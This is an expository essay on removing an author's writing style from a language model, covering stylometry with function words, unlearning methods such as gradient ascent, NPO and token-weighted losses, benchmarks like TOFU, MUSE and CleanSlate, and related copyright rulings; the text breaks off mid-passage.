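# Removing an author's style from a language model, and testing the removal with stylometry

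## Function words, authorship and unlearning

Stylometry is the statistical study of writing style, used mainly to work out who wrote a text. Machine unlearning is the attempt to change a trained model so that it behaves as if certain data had never been part of its training. Someone who wants to remove an author's influence from a language model can use unlearning methods to attempt the removal and stylometry to check the result. However, stylometrists identify authors largely by words such as "the", "of" and "upon", while unlearning researchers mostly test for names, facts and quoted passages.

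A language model works with tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and it writes by repeatedly drawing from those probabilities. Training runs the model on real text and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, to make the token that actually follows more probable. This lowers the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true next token, averaged over the text. Because the average includes every token, a model training on Jane Austen's novels gets better at predicting where she would put a "which" as well as where she would put "Darcy".

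### Function words and the Federalist papers

Content words (most nouns, main verbs, adjectives and names) carry subject matter. They form an open class because speakers constantly coin new ones. Function words (articles, prepositions, conjunctions, pronouns and auxiliary verbs) do grammatical work and carry little subject matter. They form a closed class, and Kestemont (2014) remarks in *Function Words in Authorship Attribution* that it is hard to invent a new preposition. Kestemont also cites a figure that less than 0.04% of the vocabulary supplies over half of the words in daily speech.

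The border between function words and content words is a matter of convention. *Did Mary Shelley Write Frankenstein?* (2026) notes that stylometry has no authoritative list of function words, and that many researchers use the 100 or 200 most frequent words in their texts instead. A list made this way soon includes content words. *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human* (2025) used only the 27 most frequent words in its essays and encyclopedia entries, where "life" ranked 30th.

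The classic demonstration that function words can help identify an author involves 77 essays urging New York to ratify the US Constitution. Alexander Hamilton, John Jay and James Madison published them anonymously in 1787 and 1788, and historians long disagreed over whether Hamilton or Madison wrote 12 of them. *Inference in an Authorship Problem* (Mosteller and Wallace, 1963) tried to settle the question by counting. Sentence length was useless because Hamilton averaged 34.55 words and Madison 34.59. Topic words were risky because either man would write "war" often in an essay on the armed forces and hardly at all in one on voting. The word "upon" distinguished them much better, since Hamilton used it about three times in every thousand words and Madison about once in six thousand.

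Mosteller and Wallace combined evidence from many words. From about 94,000 words by Hamilton and 114,000 by Madison, they estimated how often each man used each word and how much that rate varied between papers. For each disputed paper, they then compared the probability of a word's observed count if Hamilton was the author with its probability if Madison was. One of their illustrations uses "also", with assumed rates of 0.25 per thousand words for Hamilton and 0.5 for Madison. Four uses in a 2,000-word paper have a probability of 0.00158 under Hamilton's rate and 0.0153 under Madison's, so the count favours Madison by about 10 to 1. The logarithm of such a ratio is a log-likelihood ratio. If the words occur independently of one another, these logarithms can be added, so many words that each provide weak evidence can together provide strong evidence.

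Mosteller and Wallace used 30 words from a pool of 165 in their final calculation, which attributed all 12 papers to Madison. The weakest result was for No. 55, with odds of 80 to 1 after they reduced the odds to allow for their approximations. They had not expected the plainest words to work best. A group of eight ("to", "this", "there", "on", "of", "by", "an" and "also") provided more evidence than "upon", and far more than rare but distinctive words such as Madison's "whilst".

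In a smaller study in the same paper, function words lost less of their ability to distinguish the two authors on new text than more meaningful words did. Mosteller and Wallace chose and weighted words using half of the papers of known authorship, then tested them on the other half. On each half, they measured how many standard deviations apart the two authors' scores lay. The gap rose from 3.3 to 3.8 for "upon" and fell from 3.5 to 2.5 for a group made up mostly of common function words. For a group of more meaningful words, including "innovation" and "vigor", it fell from 2.7 to 0.9.

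Words like "of" and "by" are dependable markers of authorship because everyone who writes in a language has to use them, and they occur often enough to give steady counts. They also depend little on topic, though Mosteller and Wallace found pronouns and auxiliary verbs "dangerously contextual", and many later researchers delete pronouns before counting. Another common explanation is that writers choose these words without much attention. Kestemont thinks this is plausible but poorly supported, since the experiments behind it concern readers. People asked to count the letter "f" in a sentence tend to miss the one in "of", which is suggestive but isn't evidence about how people write. Even so, Nerbonne (2007), in *The Exact Analysis of Text*, reports that most work on authorship still looks to frequent words first and combines weak evidence from many of them.

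Function words are only part of an author's style. In *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch, each on the books of one of eight novelists, and held out one book per author. Each held-out book had its lowest loss under its own author's model. The researchers then replaced every content word with a placeholder and trained new models. With only function words and their positions to learn from, these models still picked up reliable author-specific patterns for five of the eight novelists. Models trained with the function words replaced instead did so for six. Both sets of models did worse than those trained on the full text, and the difference between the two was not statistically significant. Eight novelists are a small sample, but the results indicate that next-token training absorbs an author's habits with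 function words, and that removing only those habits would still leave the author recognisable.

### The standard for unlearning

An unlearning request divides the training data into a forget set, the texts whose influence should be removed, and a retain set, on which the model's behaviour should stay the same. The cleanest way to comply is to discard the model and train a new one in the same way on the retain set alone. Unlearning has worked to the extent that the altered model behaves like this new model, called the retrained reference. Retraining a large model takes too much computation to repeat for every request, so most methods instead give the existing model a short extra round of training that aims to bring its behaviour close to the reference's.

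Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) point out in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* that the retrained reference may predict some of the forget set correctly, because it has learned similar things from other data. Only the additional influence of the forget set has to be removed. They would call this "untraining", and keep "unlearning" for the removal of a whole concept or behaviour. The point matters a good deal for common words. A model trained without Hamilton's writing will still use "upon" at some rate, because the word appears in other authors' work, so only the excess over that rate has to be removed.

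Retraining also doesn't produce a single reference model, because two training runs that differ only in their random starting point and the order of their data produce slightly different weights. A small gap between an unlearned model and one reference may therefore mean nothing if two references differ by as much.

### Gradient ascent and NPO

Write $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ for the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to a text $y$ after a prompt $x$. The simplest unlearning method, gradient ascent, minimises

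$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GA}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget set}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over the forget set. This is ordinary training run backwards: it raises the loss on the forget texts and so makes them less and less probable.

Gradient ascent has no built-in stopping point, because the logarithm of a probability has no lower limit. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) shows in a simple classifier that the updates stay about as strong on an example the model has already unlearned. In the paper's language-model experiments, gradient ascent improved forgetting briefly, but then the model began to produce gibberish.

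Their remedy, Negative Preference Optimisation (NPO), adapts a technique that trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one dispreferred. NPO drops the preferred answer and puts the forget text in the place of the dispreferred one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NPO}}(\theta)=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget set}}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right].$$

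Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model before unlearning and $\beta$ is a positive constant. Minimising the formula makes each forget text less probable than in the original model, and the gradient shrinks as the text becomes improbable.

The fading follows from differentiating the formula. If $r$ is the ratio inside the brackets, NPO multiplies the gradient-ascent push by $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$. At the start $r=1$ and the multiplier is 1. If $\beta=0.1$, a usual setting, and each token of a 50-token text has become about 2.7 times less probable, the multiplier is roughly 0.013, so training barely lowers the text's probability any further. The loss cannot fall below zero, and the method approaches gradient ascent as $\beta$ shrinks towards zero. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) accordingly describes NPO as a stabilised form of gradient ascent. Developers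 often add a term that keeps the model's behaviour steady on the retain set.

In both formulas $\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is a sum over all the tokens of $y$. Neither contains anything that treats "Hogwarts" differently from "the".

### What TOFU and MUSE score

Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) built the *TOFU* benchmark from 200 invented authors so that they could control exactly what a model knew about each one. Each author has 20 questions and answers on topics such as birthplace, parents, books and prizes. A model first trains on all 200 authors and then has to forget 2, 10 or 20 of them. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the de facto testbed for unlearning in language models.

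TOFU gives two headline scores. Model utility combines the probability of correct answers, their word overlap with the reference answers and a measure called the truth ratio, taken over the retained authors, real authors and general knowledge. Forget quality uses the truth ratio on the forgotten authors. For a question $q$, that ratio is

$$R=\frac{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}P(\hat a_i\mid q)^{1/|\hat a_i|}}{P(\tilde a\mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}},$$

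where $\tilde a$ is a paraphrase of the right answer, the five $\hat a_i$ are wrong answers in the same form, and the exponents correct for length. A statistical test then compares the ratios from the unlearned model with those from a model trained on the retained authors only. A high p-value, meaning that the test cannot tell the two apart, counts as good forgetting. None of the methods that Maini and colleagues first tried reached even 0.05 when forgetting two authors, and on larger forget sets the ones that scored well had become unusable. NPO later did much better, and Zhang and colleagues report reasonable results even when forgetting half of the data.

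None of this concerns how an author writes, because GPT-4, an OpenAI model, composed the whole dataset, and the 200 "authors" are biographies in the same style. That style had marked habits. In an early version, GPT-4 kept using "echoes", "shadows", "tides" and "whispers" in the invented book titles, until Maini and colleagues supplied more varied details. A model that perfectly forgot 20 of the authors could still learn GPT-4's use of common words from the other 180, and so could the retrained reference. The truth ratio also sets style aside by design. In one example, the right answer gives an author's "primary literary genre" as historical fiction and the wrong answer gives it as romance, in otherwise identical sentences, so the effects of the model's habits with function words largely cancel out.

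*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) comes closer, because its forget sets are real prose. It uses the Harry Potter novels and a collection of BBC news articles, and judges an unlearned model on six criteria. The first three are whether the model continues passages word for word, whether it can answer questions about the content, and whether an outsider can detect that the texts were in its training data. The other three matter to the developer, and are whether the model stays useful, copes with larger forget sets and withstands repeated unlearning requests. On the novels, plain gradient ascent and plain NPO both cut copying and knowledge to zero, but they also cut usefulness from 66.9 to zero. The reference model, retrained without the books, scored 14.3 for copying and 28.9 for knowledge, so zero is below the target. NPO with a term to preserve performance on the retain set came nearer,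 at 17.0 and 25.0, and kept a usefulness of 44.6.

A model could do well on all six points and still write like J. K. Rowling. The copying score measures overlap with particular passages, and the detection test checks whether particular texts were in the training data. Neither measures how often the model uses one common word rather than another in new writing.

### The question

Several recent methods go further than NPO and deliberately spare common words. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) classes function words and punctuation as "structural" and targets names, dates and quantities instead. *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (Koh, Baek and colleagues, 2026) unlearns words less strongly when the model can easily predict them, and *Not Every Token Needs Forgetting* (2025) selects tokens that carry information unique to the forget set. Sparing common words is reasonable because making "the"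 and "of" less likely can damage a model's general language ability. But Madison was identified by his use of such words, so these methods may leave the source's habits in using them intact.

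## Stating what is to be removed

A developer who says that a model has forgotten an author could mean several things, and evidence for one may not be evidence for another. Winifred Stagg, a novelist invented for this example, published eleven crime novels set in a fishing port, and a developer trained a language model on all of them. Reviewers quote her opening lines, younger novelists imitate her, and fans post their own stories about her detective, Inspector Pell. Her estate asks the developer to remove her from the model, and months later the developer announces that the model has forgotten her.

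### Four claims about one novelist

The developer may mean that the model no longer reproduces Stagg's text (the text claim). Someone could refute this by giving the model half a paragraph from one of the novels and getting the other half back. The claim needs a probability threshold, because a model that draws its words at random could in principle produce any passage. *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (Jha, Allouah and colleagues, 2026) counts a passage as extractable if the model, after seeing 100 characters, gives the next 100 a probability of at least 0.001, which means about one exact match in a thousand attempts at the threshold.

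The developer may instead mean that the model no longer knows about Stagg and her books (the facts claim). If the model can name the boat where Pell finds the first body, the claim is false, unless the name was easy to guess. A model can know a plot without being able to recite a page of it, and a developer may want that. Jha and colleagues wrote 12,088 questions, such as where the Dursleys make Harry Potter sleep, to check that models that have stopped reciting a work can still answer questions about it.

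The style claim is that the model no longer writes like Stagg. Testing it requires new writing from the model. Someone could ask for stories on subjects Stagg never wrote about and use a stylometric test to compare them with her novels and those of comparable writers. If the test attributes the stories to Stagg much more often than it does unrelated prose, the model still has her style. The wording of the request also matters, because a model that refuses to "write like Winifred Stagg" may still write in her style when asked for a crime story set in a port.

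The most demanding claim is that the model behaves as if it had never trained on her novels (the retraining claim). This claim fails if, on any measurement, the unlearned model falls clearly outside the range of several reference models retrained without the novels. It might predict an unpublished Stagg manuscript better than they do, which would suggest that some of her influence remains. It might also predict the manuscript much worse, because the developer has pushed it further from her style than retraining would have.

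### Untraining and unlearning

Researchers disagree about which of these goals deserves the name "unlearning". Triantafillou and colleagues start from a formal version of the retraining claim. Write $D$ for the training data, $S$ for the forget set, $\mathcal{A}$ for the training procedure and $\mathcal{U}$ for the procedure that alters the trained model. For every set $R$ of possible models, the definition requires

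$$\Pr[\mathcal{A}(D\setminus S)\in R]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\mathcal{U}(\mathcal{A}(D),S,D)\in R]+\delta,$$

and the same inequality with the two models exchanged. The probabilities come from the randomness in both procedures. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0$, no outcome can be more than about 10.5% likelier under one procedure than under the other.

Triantafillou and colleagues call this untraining. In Stagg's case, $S$ is her eleven novels, and the target is a model trained on everything else. They use "unlearning" for a different target, $\mathcal{A}(D\setminus S^{\text{full}})$, where $S^{\text{full}}$ contains every training example of the concept or behaviour to be removed. The developer supplies only some of those examples, and the method has to generalise to the rest. They classify removing an artistic style as unlearning. For Stagg, $S^{\text{full}}$ would include the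 imitations and the fan fiction as well as the novels.

Untraining and unlearning can require very different changes. If imitators had written so much that leaving out Stagg's own books would hardly alter the model, correct untraining would change it very little, but unlearning would still require a large change. A method built for one goal can also fail at the other. Triantafillou and colleagues point to experiments with corrupted training data, in which methods designed for untraining failed catastrophically when researchers could identify only part of the corrupted data.

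Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, would reserve "machine unlearning" for matching a model retrained without a precisely specified forget set, which Triantafillou and colleagues call untraining. They would give everything else another name, such as suppression, editing or refusal. They give the example of a request to "forget Stephen King", which might cover facts about his life, his works, quotations from them or discussion of the film adaptations. Somebody has to decide what the model should and shouldn't do before anyone can measure success, so they consider this a question of policy rather than of deleting data. They class gradient ascent and NPO as suppression, because neither guarantees a match to the retrained model.

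Their complaint about evidence seems more important than the one about vocabulary. Many evaluations count any failure to give the reference answer as forgetting. A model that refused every question about Stagg would get a perfect score on such a test, even though a model retrained without her novels could answer some of the questions using what it learned from reviews. Yoon and colleagues note that several later studies used TOFU but left out its comparison with a retrained model. They also describe a model trained on unauthorised worked solutions in mathematics. If it can no longer solve those problems but still solves many other hard ones, it may have kept a general skill that it learned from the solutions. Style is similar, since it can appear in sentences that the source never wrote.

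The two papers use "unlearning" for nearly opposite goals, so an auditor can't tell from the word alone which standard a developer has in mind. A developer would be more informative by naming the comparison model, which might be one trained without Stagg's novels or one trained without anything that resembles them.

### How the style claim and the retraining claim conflict

A model retrained without Stagg's novels may still be able to write like her. Suppose the original model uses "upon" 12 times per 10,000 words when asked for a story in Stagg's manner, and twice per 10,000 in other crime stories. A reference model retrained without her novels, but with quotations from them and work by her imitators, uses it 7 times when asked for the same kind of story. The retraining claim requires a rate near 7, but a stylometric test may still attribute stories with that rate to Stagg, so the style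 claim may require a rate closer to 2. A developer who lowers the rate to 2 has made the model measurably different from one that was never trained on the books.

The numbers are invented, but text does spread this way. Jha and colleagues searched a training corpus for the words of "Never Gonna Give You Up". Matches of 25 words or more covered 56.4% of the song and came from at least 147 documents. The lyrics also appear in a Python file, a news report on a flash mob and a restaurant review. A work's wording can also come from older texts. About 20% of "Red Terror", a song by The Weeknd, matched seven-word runs in a corpus that predates it, because the song quotes a poem from 1910. Deleting the official copy of a work therefore leaves much of its wording in the training data.

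These findings are about wording, and the evidence on style is more limited. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (Scharrenberg and Sun, 2026) reports that models already wrote somewhat like a group of historical Dutch authors before the researchers trained them on those authors' books. However, the models' earlier training data may have included some of the same works.

Removing the imitators too would bring the two claims closer together, but it is hard to know where to stop. Stagg and her contemporaries presumably learned some of the same habits from older novelists. A forget set covering everyone who shares those habits could include much of twentieth-century English fiction. Triantafillou and colleagues accept that their definition of unlearning makes sense only where a well-defined part of the data is responsible for the behaviour. An author's facts or catchphrases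 may meet that condition, but a slightly high rate of "upon" probably doesn't.

The choice between the claims depends on why someone wants the removal. If the estate objects that the developer used the novels without a licence, the retraining claim is enough to meet the objection, and any resemblance that comes from other people's books is irrelevant. But if the estate objects that readers can get new "Stagg" novels from the model for free, the retraining claim could be true without the problem being solved.

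### Copyright and style in the United States

US copyright law protects what an author wrote, not how they wrote it. Section 102(b) of the Copyright Act excludes ideas, methods and concepts from protection, and American lawyers generally treat style itself the same way. A new story that used "upon" at Stagg's rate but none of her sentences, characters or plots would not infringe, though a story that borrowed Inspector Pell might.

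Style can still matter indirectly through the defence of fair use, which permits some unlicensed copying. Courts weigh four factors, including the effect on the market for the copied work. In a pre-publication report on AI training in May 2025, the US Copyright Office accepted that copyright doesn't protect style as such. But it argued that a model trained on an author's books could flood the market with similar material and reduce the author's sales, even if no output copied a protected passage.

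In June 2025, two federal judges in California disagreed about this theory, known as market dilution. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, William Alsup compared the authors' complaint to objecting that teaching schoolchildren to write well would lead to competing books. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Vince Chhabria thought market dilution could often defeat a fair-use defence, but ruled for Meta because the authors had offered no meaningful evidence of it. Both are trial court rulings, which do not bind other judges. If Chhabria's view prevails, a developer could have a legal reason to remove an author's style even though nobody owns it, and evidence that readers enjoy a model's imitations would become relevant in court.

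### GEMA v OpenAI

The central German ruling on copying within a language model itself is *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), the judgment of the Regional Court of Munich I (LG München I) in GEMA v OpenAI. GEMA, which collects royalties for composers and lyricists, sued over nine German song lyrics. With web search switched off, its lawyers had asked ChatGPT simple questions, such as what the lyrics of a given song were, and had received versions of the lyrics.

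On 11 November 2025 the court held that a model which has memorised a text contains a reproduction of it. GEMA only had to show that the parameters together fixed each song's text and that a prompt could bring it out, not that a separate block of data held it. The court also held that the German exception for text and data mining covers copies made in preparing the training material but not the training itself. It held OpenAI, rather than the user, responsible for the model's output in response to simple prompts.

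The order separately covers lyrics in the model and lyrics in the chatbot's answers. A filter that blocks the answers addresses only the second. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* reports that the court recognised how hard it is to take training data out of a finished model, but still made the provider responsible for preventing further infringement. The text claim therefore needs to specify whether the model cannot produce the passage or a safeguard only stops it from reaching the user.

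Legal scholars are divided over the ruling. Förster (2026) cites Hofmann, who finds it convincing at its core, and Peukert, who objects that a model's parameters do not represent any particular work. If Peukert's view prevailed on appeal, the part of the order about the model would be at risk of being overturned, while the part about the answers could still be upheld on other grounds. OpenAI filed its appeal in early December 2025, according to the Swiss law firm MME (2026). At the start of September 2026, the case-tracker entry *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* still listed the case as pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich.

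The same chamber repeated its view of model weights on 31 July 2026, in GEMA's case against the music generator Suno. It prohibited Suno from storing five songs and the refrain of a sixth as parameters in Germany (LG München I, 2026). The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court compared the model to an MP3 or JPEG file, which also discards detail and still counts as a copy. It adds that a UK court had reached the opposite conclusion in Getty's case against Stability AI. The Munich court also applied US fair-use law to the training, which took place in the United States, and found that it infringed there too. *KI-Urteil* (2026) reports that this judgment is not final either.

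GEMA's staff had prompted Suno with the original lyrics, the title and a musical style such as "Disco, late 70s". The court's order covers the listed songs and adaptations of them, but does not stop Suno from generating other disco music.

### Does EU law protect stylistic choices?

Scharrenberg and Sun give a broader account of European law, in which infringement depends on "substantial similarity" in expressive elements, including narrative structure, character development and stylistic choices. If this meant that the law protected an author's manner of writing in itself, European developers might have a legal duty to make the style claim true.

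The case law better supports a narrower reading. The Court of Justice of the European Union protects a work if it is "the author's own intellectual creation". In *Infopaq* (2009), it held that an eleven-word extract from a newspaper article could meet this standard but single words could not, because an author's creativity lies in the choice, sequence and combination of words. The law therefore protects Stagg's stylistic choices as part of a particular paragraph, and someone who rewrites that paragraph too closely may infringe. The ruling gives less support to protecting her general fondness for "upon" in a text that shares none of her paragraphs. Scharrenberg and Sun observe that copyright protects expression rather than ideas, and they want legal experts to check how their similarity scores relate to infringement.

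EU law also has an exception for caricature, parody and pastiche. In a 2025 opinion to the Court of Justice, Advocate General Emiliou proposed to treat pastiche as open imitation that evokes an existing work while being noticeably different from it. Scharrenberg and Sun use these criteria to judge whether a similarity might be lawful. An imitator needs the exception only after taking protected expression, for instance by working a recognisable Stagg passage into a new story. A story that takes only her habits does not need it, so the exception does not imply that imitating a style is normally unlawful.

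So the Munich rulings support a demand that the text claim be true, at least in Germany and for now. Copyright law gives Stagg's estate much less support for demanding that the style claim be true. The estate could still get a developer to promise this by contract, and a developer might promise it voluntarily.

### From a request to a forget set

Once the parties agree on a claim, someone has to turn it into a forget set, the specific texts that an unlearning method works on. Jha and colleagues built the CleanSlate benchmark to test this step. It contains 4,616 songs from the Billboard charts and 50 books, with a record of which works each of six models could reproduce. Each request named 50 works that a model should stop reproducing, and the researchers varied how they chose the forget set.

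Three of their procedures built a forget set by searching large training corpora for text that overlapped with the requested works, as a developer might. For a fourth, the researchers deliberately cheated by using the passages on which they would later test the model. They ran SimNPO, a variant of NPO, on each forget set and counted the passages the models could still reproduce, both from the requested works and from works nobody had asked to remove.

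| How the researchers chose the forget set | Fall in extractable passages, requested works | Fall in extractable passages, other works |
|---|---|---|
| Word search in a pretraining corpus | 21.4% | 23.4% |
| Word search in a later-stage training corpus | 20.5% | 26.1% |
| Exact-match search in the later-stage corpus | 21.6% | 26.2% |
| The test passages themselves | 99.4% | 86.3% |

When search procedures chose the forget set, the models lost slightly more of the other works than of the requested ones. Using the test passages as the forget set removed almost all of the requested text, but it also removed most of the other text and lowered average scores on general tests, such as mathematics and reading, by 5.5 percentage points. The forget sets differed in size, and larger ones meant more training steps, so the table doesn't isolate the quality of the selection. It does show that training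 suppressed other text even when the exact passages to suppress were known.

The unlearning method mattered as much as the data. On three of the models, the forget sets from the first row of the table cut extractable passages from the requested works by 10.5% with SimNPO, 32.8% with RMU and 98.2% with UNDIAL. RMU disturbs the model's internal representations of the forget texts, while UNDIAL trains the model towards an adjusted version of its own predictions. UNDIAL's removal was again indiscriminate, since it also cut extractable passages from other works by 83.5%. An audit of a forget set with one method may therefore be a poor guide to how the set performs with another.

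CleanSlate also provides some evidence that the text claim can hold when the facts claim does not. When Jha and colleagues gave UNDIAL the test passages, the same three models stopped reproducing the requested works altogether, but accuracy on questions about the collection fell by only 2.6 points. With SimNPO, accuracy fell by 1.0 point for Olmo-3-7B and by 21.9 points for Qwen3-8B.

The study did not measure style, so its numbers don't apply directly to Stagg, but her developer faces the same choice. A forget set limited to the eleven novels omits quotations and imitations from which the model may also have learned her habits, while one that includes every port-town detective story may damage the model's ability to write like anyone else in the genre. The developer's announcement is hard to assess unless it comes with the forget set, the method and a statement of what they were meant to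 achieve.

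## How unlearning methods choose which words to forget

Even a well-chosen forget set is mostly ordinary English. Stagg's eleven novels mention Inspector Pell and the fishing port, but they also use "the", "was" and "said" many thousands of times. A model that unlearned those words as strongly as "Pell" would lose much of its ability to write.

In *Who's Harry Potter?*, an early attempt to remove a series of novels from a language model, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) described two problems with penalising Meta's Llama 2 for each word of the Harry Potter books that it predicted correctly. First, when Harry introduces himself with the words "My name is", penalising the prediction "Harry" would remove little knowledge of the novels. It would instead damage the model's grasp that a name should follow "my name is". Second, after "Harry Potter's two best friends are", the model gave nearly all of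 its probability to "Ron" and "Hermione", so enough penalties on "Ron" would only make "Hermione" the most likely answer.

Eldan and Russinovich therefore trained the model towards substitute words. For each position in the books, they estimated what a model that had never seen them would predict. GPT-4 drew up a dictionary of about 1,500 names and expressions with generic replacements, such as "Skyball" for "Quidditch", and the original model predicted each next word of the translated text. They also trained a second copy of the model further on the books, to see which words this made more likely. A language model gives every candidate token a raw score, or logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. Eldan and Russinovich lowered the logits that the extra training had raised:

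$$v_{\text{generic}}=v_{\text{baseline}}-\alpha\,\max\left(0,\;v_{\text{reinforced}}-v_{\text{baseline}}\right),$$

with $\alpha=5$. The token with the highest resulting logit became the training target.

This procedure affects function words too, because it gives almost every position a target. In one passage, the target for "Ron" was "her", and the target for the first part of "Ravenclaw" was "the". After 120 training steps, the probability of "the" following "Harry Potter studies" rose from 0.09 to 0.57, and the probability of "magic" fell from 0.22 to zero. The model's score for familiarity with the books fell from 0.290 to 0.007, and it lost only a little accuracy on general tests. However, it still named Hogwarts in a list of fictional schools. A reply, *The Boy Who Survived* (2024), argues that removing Harry Potter is harder than Eldan and Russinovich reported.

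Most later methods went back to the penalty, but made it stronger for some words than for others.

### The weighted loss

Suppose a forget text consists of the tokens $y_1,\dots,y_n$ after a prompt $x$. Give each token a weight $w_i$ and minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}(\theta)=\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\log \pi_\theta(y_i\mid x,y_{<i}),$$

where $y_{<i}$ means the tokens before $y_i$. From here on, "weight" means the multiplier $w_i$, and "parameters" means the model's internal numbers.

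If every weight is 1, this is gradient ascent. With a weight of zero, training no longer directly lowers a token's probability, and with a negative weight it raises that probability, as ordinary training does. Content-focused unlearning gives the largest weights to the tokens that seem to carry information. Its variants differ mainly in how they identify those tokens.

How hard training pushes against a token depends on both its weight $w_i$ and its probability. If the model gives the actual token $y_i$ probability $p_i$, the derivative of $\log p_i$ with respect to that token's logit is $1-p_i$, so the push on the logit is $w_i(1-p_i)$. At equal weights, a token with a probability of 0.99 gets a fiftieth of the push that a token with a probability of 0.5 gets.

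A weight of zero also doesn't guarantee that the model's use of a word stays the same, because all tokens share the same parameters. *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (Zhou, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) applied NPO only to the words in TOFU answers that ChatGPT had picked out as unwanted, but the loss on the other words in those answers still rose.

### Nouns, names and answers

The simplest way to choose weights is by part of speech. FUNDIAL, a variant of UNDIAL, uses the language-processing program spaCy to find nouns or, in another version, named entities such as people and places. The corresponding mask is

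$$w_i=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } y_i \text{ is a noun (or part of a named entity)}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A function word always gets zero, however unusual the author's use of it.

Koh and colleagues object that such masks ignore context. In one TOFU example, the question is which genre the invented author Aysha Al-Hashim mostly wrote in, and the answer is that she "predominantly wrote in the genre of Love Inspired". A noun mask penalises the genre, but also "author" and the writer's name, which are already in the question.

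Other methods mark the answer itself. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) gives the example "Stephen King's first published novel is *Carrie*", in which only "Carrie" expresses the fact to remove. It treats the other words as general language ability that the model should keep. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) also applies its forgetting objective at chosen positions, such as the answer tokens in a question-and-answer pair. This makes sense for requests to remove facts, but a chapter of a novel doesn't answer a question, so it has no obvious answer to mark.

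### Weights from the model's own predictions

Several methods use the model's probabilities instead of labels. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) introduced weighted gradient ascent (WGA), which gives each token the weight $w_i=p_i^{\alpha}$, where $p_i$ is the probability the model assigns to that token. As training makes a token less likely, its weight shrinks, so the model stops unlearning words it has already forgotten. Setting $\alpha=0$ gives plain gradient ascent.

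WGA gives function words some of the largest weights because they are often easy to predict. With $\alpha=1$, each word's weight is the probability the model gives it, such as 0.95 for an "of" and 0.2 for a surname. The actual push is this weight multiplied by $1-p_i$, so the surname gets a larger push (about 0.16) than "of" (about 0.05). Even so, WGA is not designed to spare common words.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Criteria of Loss Reweighting to Enhance LLM Unlearning*, call this approach saturation and compare it with weighting by importance. For the comparison, they labelled every token in TOFU as important or unimportant by hand, and four team members reviewed each example. Important tokens got a weight of 0.7 and the rest 0.3, so function words still received a penalty. Because labelling by hand is tedious, they looked for a substitute and found that important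 tokens tended to be the less probable ones. Their method SatImp combines the two ideas:

$$w_i=p_i^{\beta_1}(1-p_i)^{\beta_2},\qquad \beta_1=5,\;\beta_2=1.$$

Under SatImp, a function word's weight depends entirely on how predictable it is at that point in the text. The weight is greatest where $\beta_1/p_i=\beta_2/(1-p_i)$, which gives $p_i=5/6$, or about 0.83. At a probability of 0.99 the word gets about a seventh of the maximum weight, and at 0.3 about a fortieth. Before repeating the later comparisons, it is worth checking the code, because Koh and colleagues' table gives the formula as $p_i^{\alpha}(1-p_i^{\alpha})$, which peaks at 0.87 when $\alpha=5$.

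Koh and colleagues argue that the probability of the actual word leaves out too much. Suppose that word has a probability of 0.5. The model might give the other half to a single alternative, or spread it over its whole vocabulary. Entropy measures the difference:

$$H_i=-\sum_{v}\pi_\theta(v\mid x,y_{<i})\log\pi_\theta(v\mid x,y_{<i}),$$

where the sum covers every token $v$ in the vocabulary. With one alternative the entropy is 0.69, and with the other half spread evenly over a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens it is about 6.6. Entropy-guided Token Weighting (ETW) makes the weights proportional to entropy and scales them to average 1:

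$$w_i=\frac{nH_i}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}H_j}.$$

Koh and colleagues expect a function word such as "the" to get a low weight because grammar often leaves few alternatives, as with the "of" in "University of Karachi". But ETW can penalise a function word quite strongly where the author had a real choice, such as between "on", "upon", "by" and "beside".

Weighting words by entropy can also work poorly on text that the model has memorised. A fact that the model reproduces perfectly has low entropy, so ETW may give it a low weight.

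### Weights from comparing predictions

Selective Unlearning, the method in *Not Every Token Needs Forgetting*, looks for the influence of the forget set more directly. It trains one assistant model on all the data and another on the retain set only. If the first gives a token the probability $p^{(1)}_i$ and the second gives it $p^{(2)}_i$, the method selects the token when

$$\left|p^{(1)}_i-p^{(2)}_i\right|>\gamma$$

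for some threshold $\gamma$. It then applies the penalty to a window of five tokens, made up of the selected token and two on either side, so as to remove the whole phrase. The assistants can be large language models or simple n-gram models, which predict a token from counts of short sequences and need only about 20 megabytes of memory.

A function word gets a weight of 1 if it is within two tokens of a selected word, and usually zero otherwise. It can also pass the threshold itself if the source's texts make it much more likely in that position, though a slight preference for "upon" may never raise its probability enough. The printed algorithm differs slightly from the description. Followed literally, it drops the two tokens after a selected word unless something else selects them. An auditor would need the code to know which function words the penalty applied to.

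Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Unlearning What Matters*, compare two predictions from one model instead. Their method, TokenUnlearn, hides all the nouns in a TOFU question and measures how much this changes the log-probability of each answer token:

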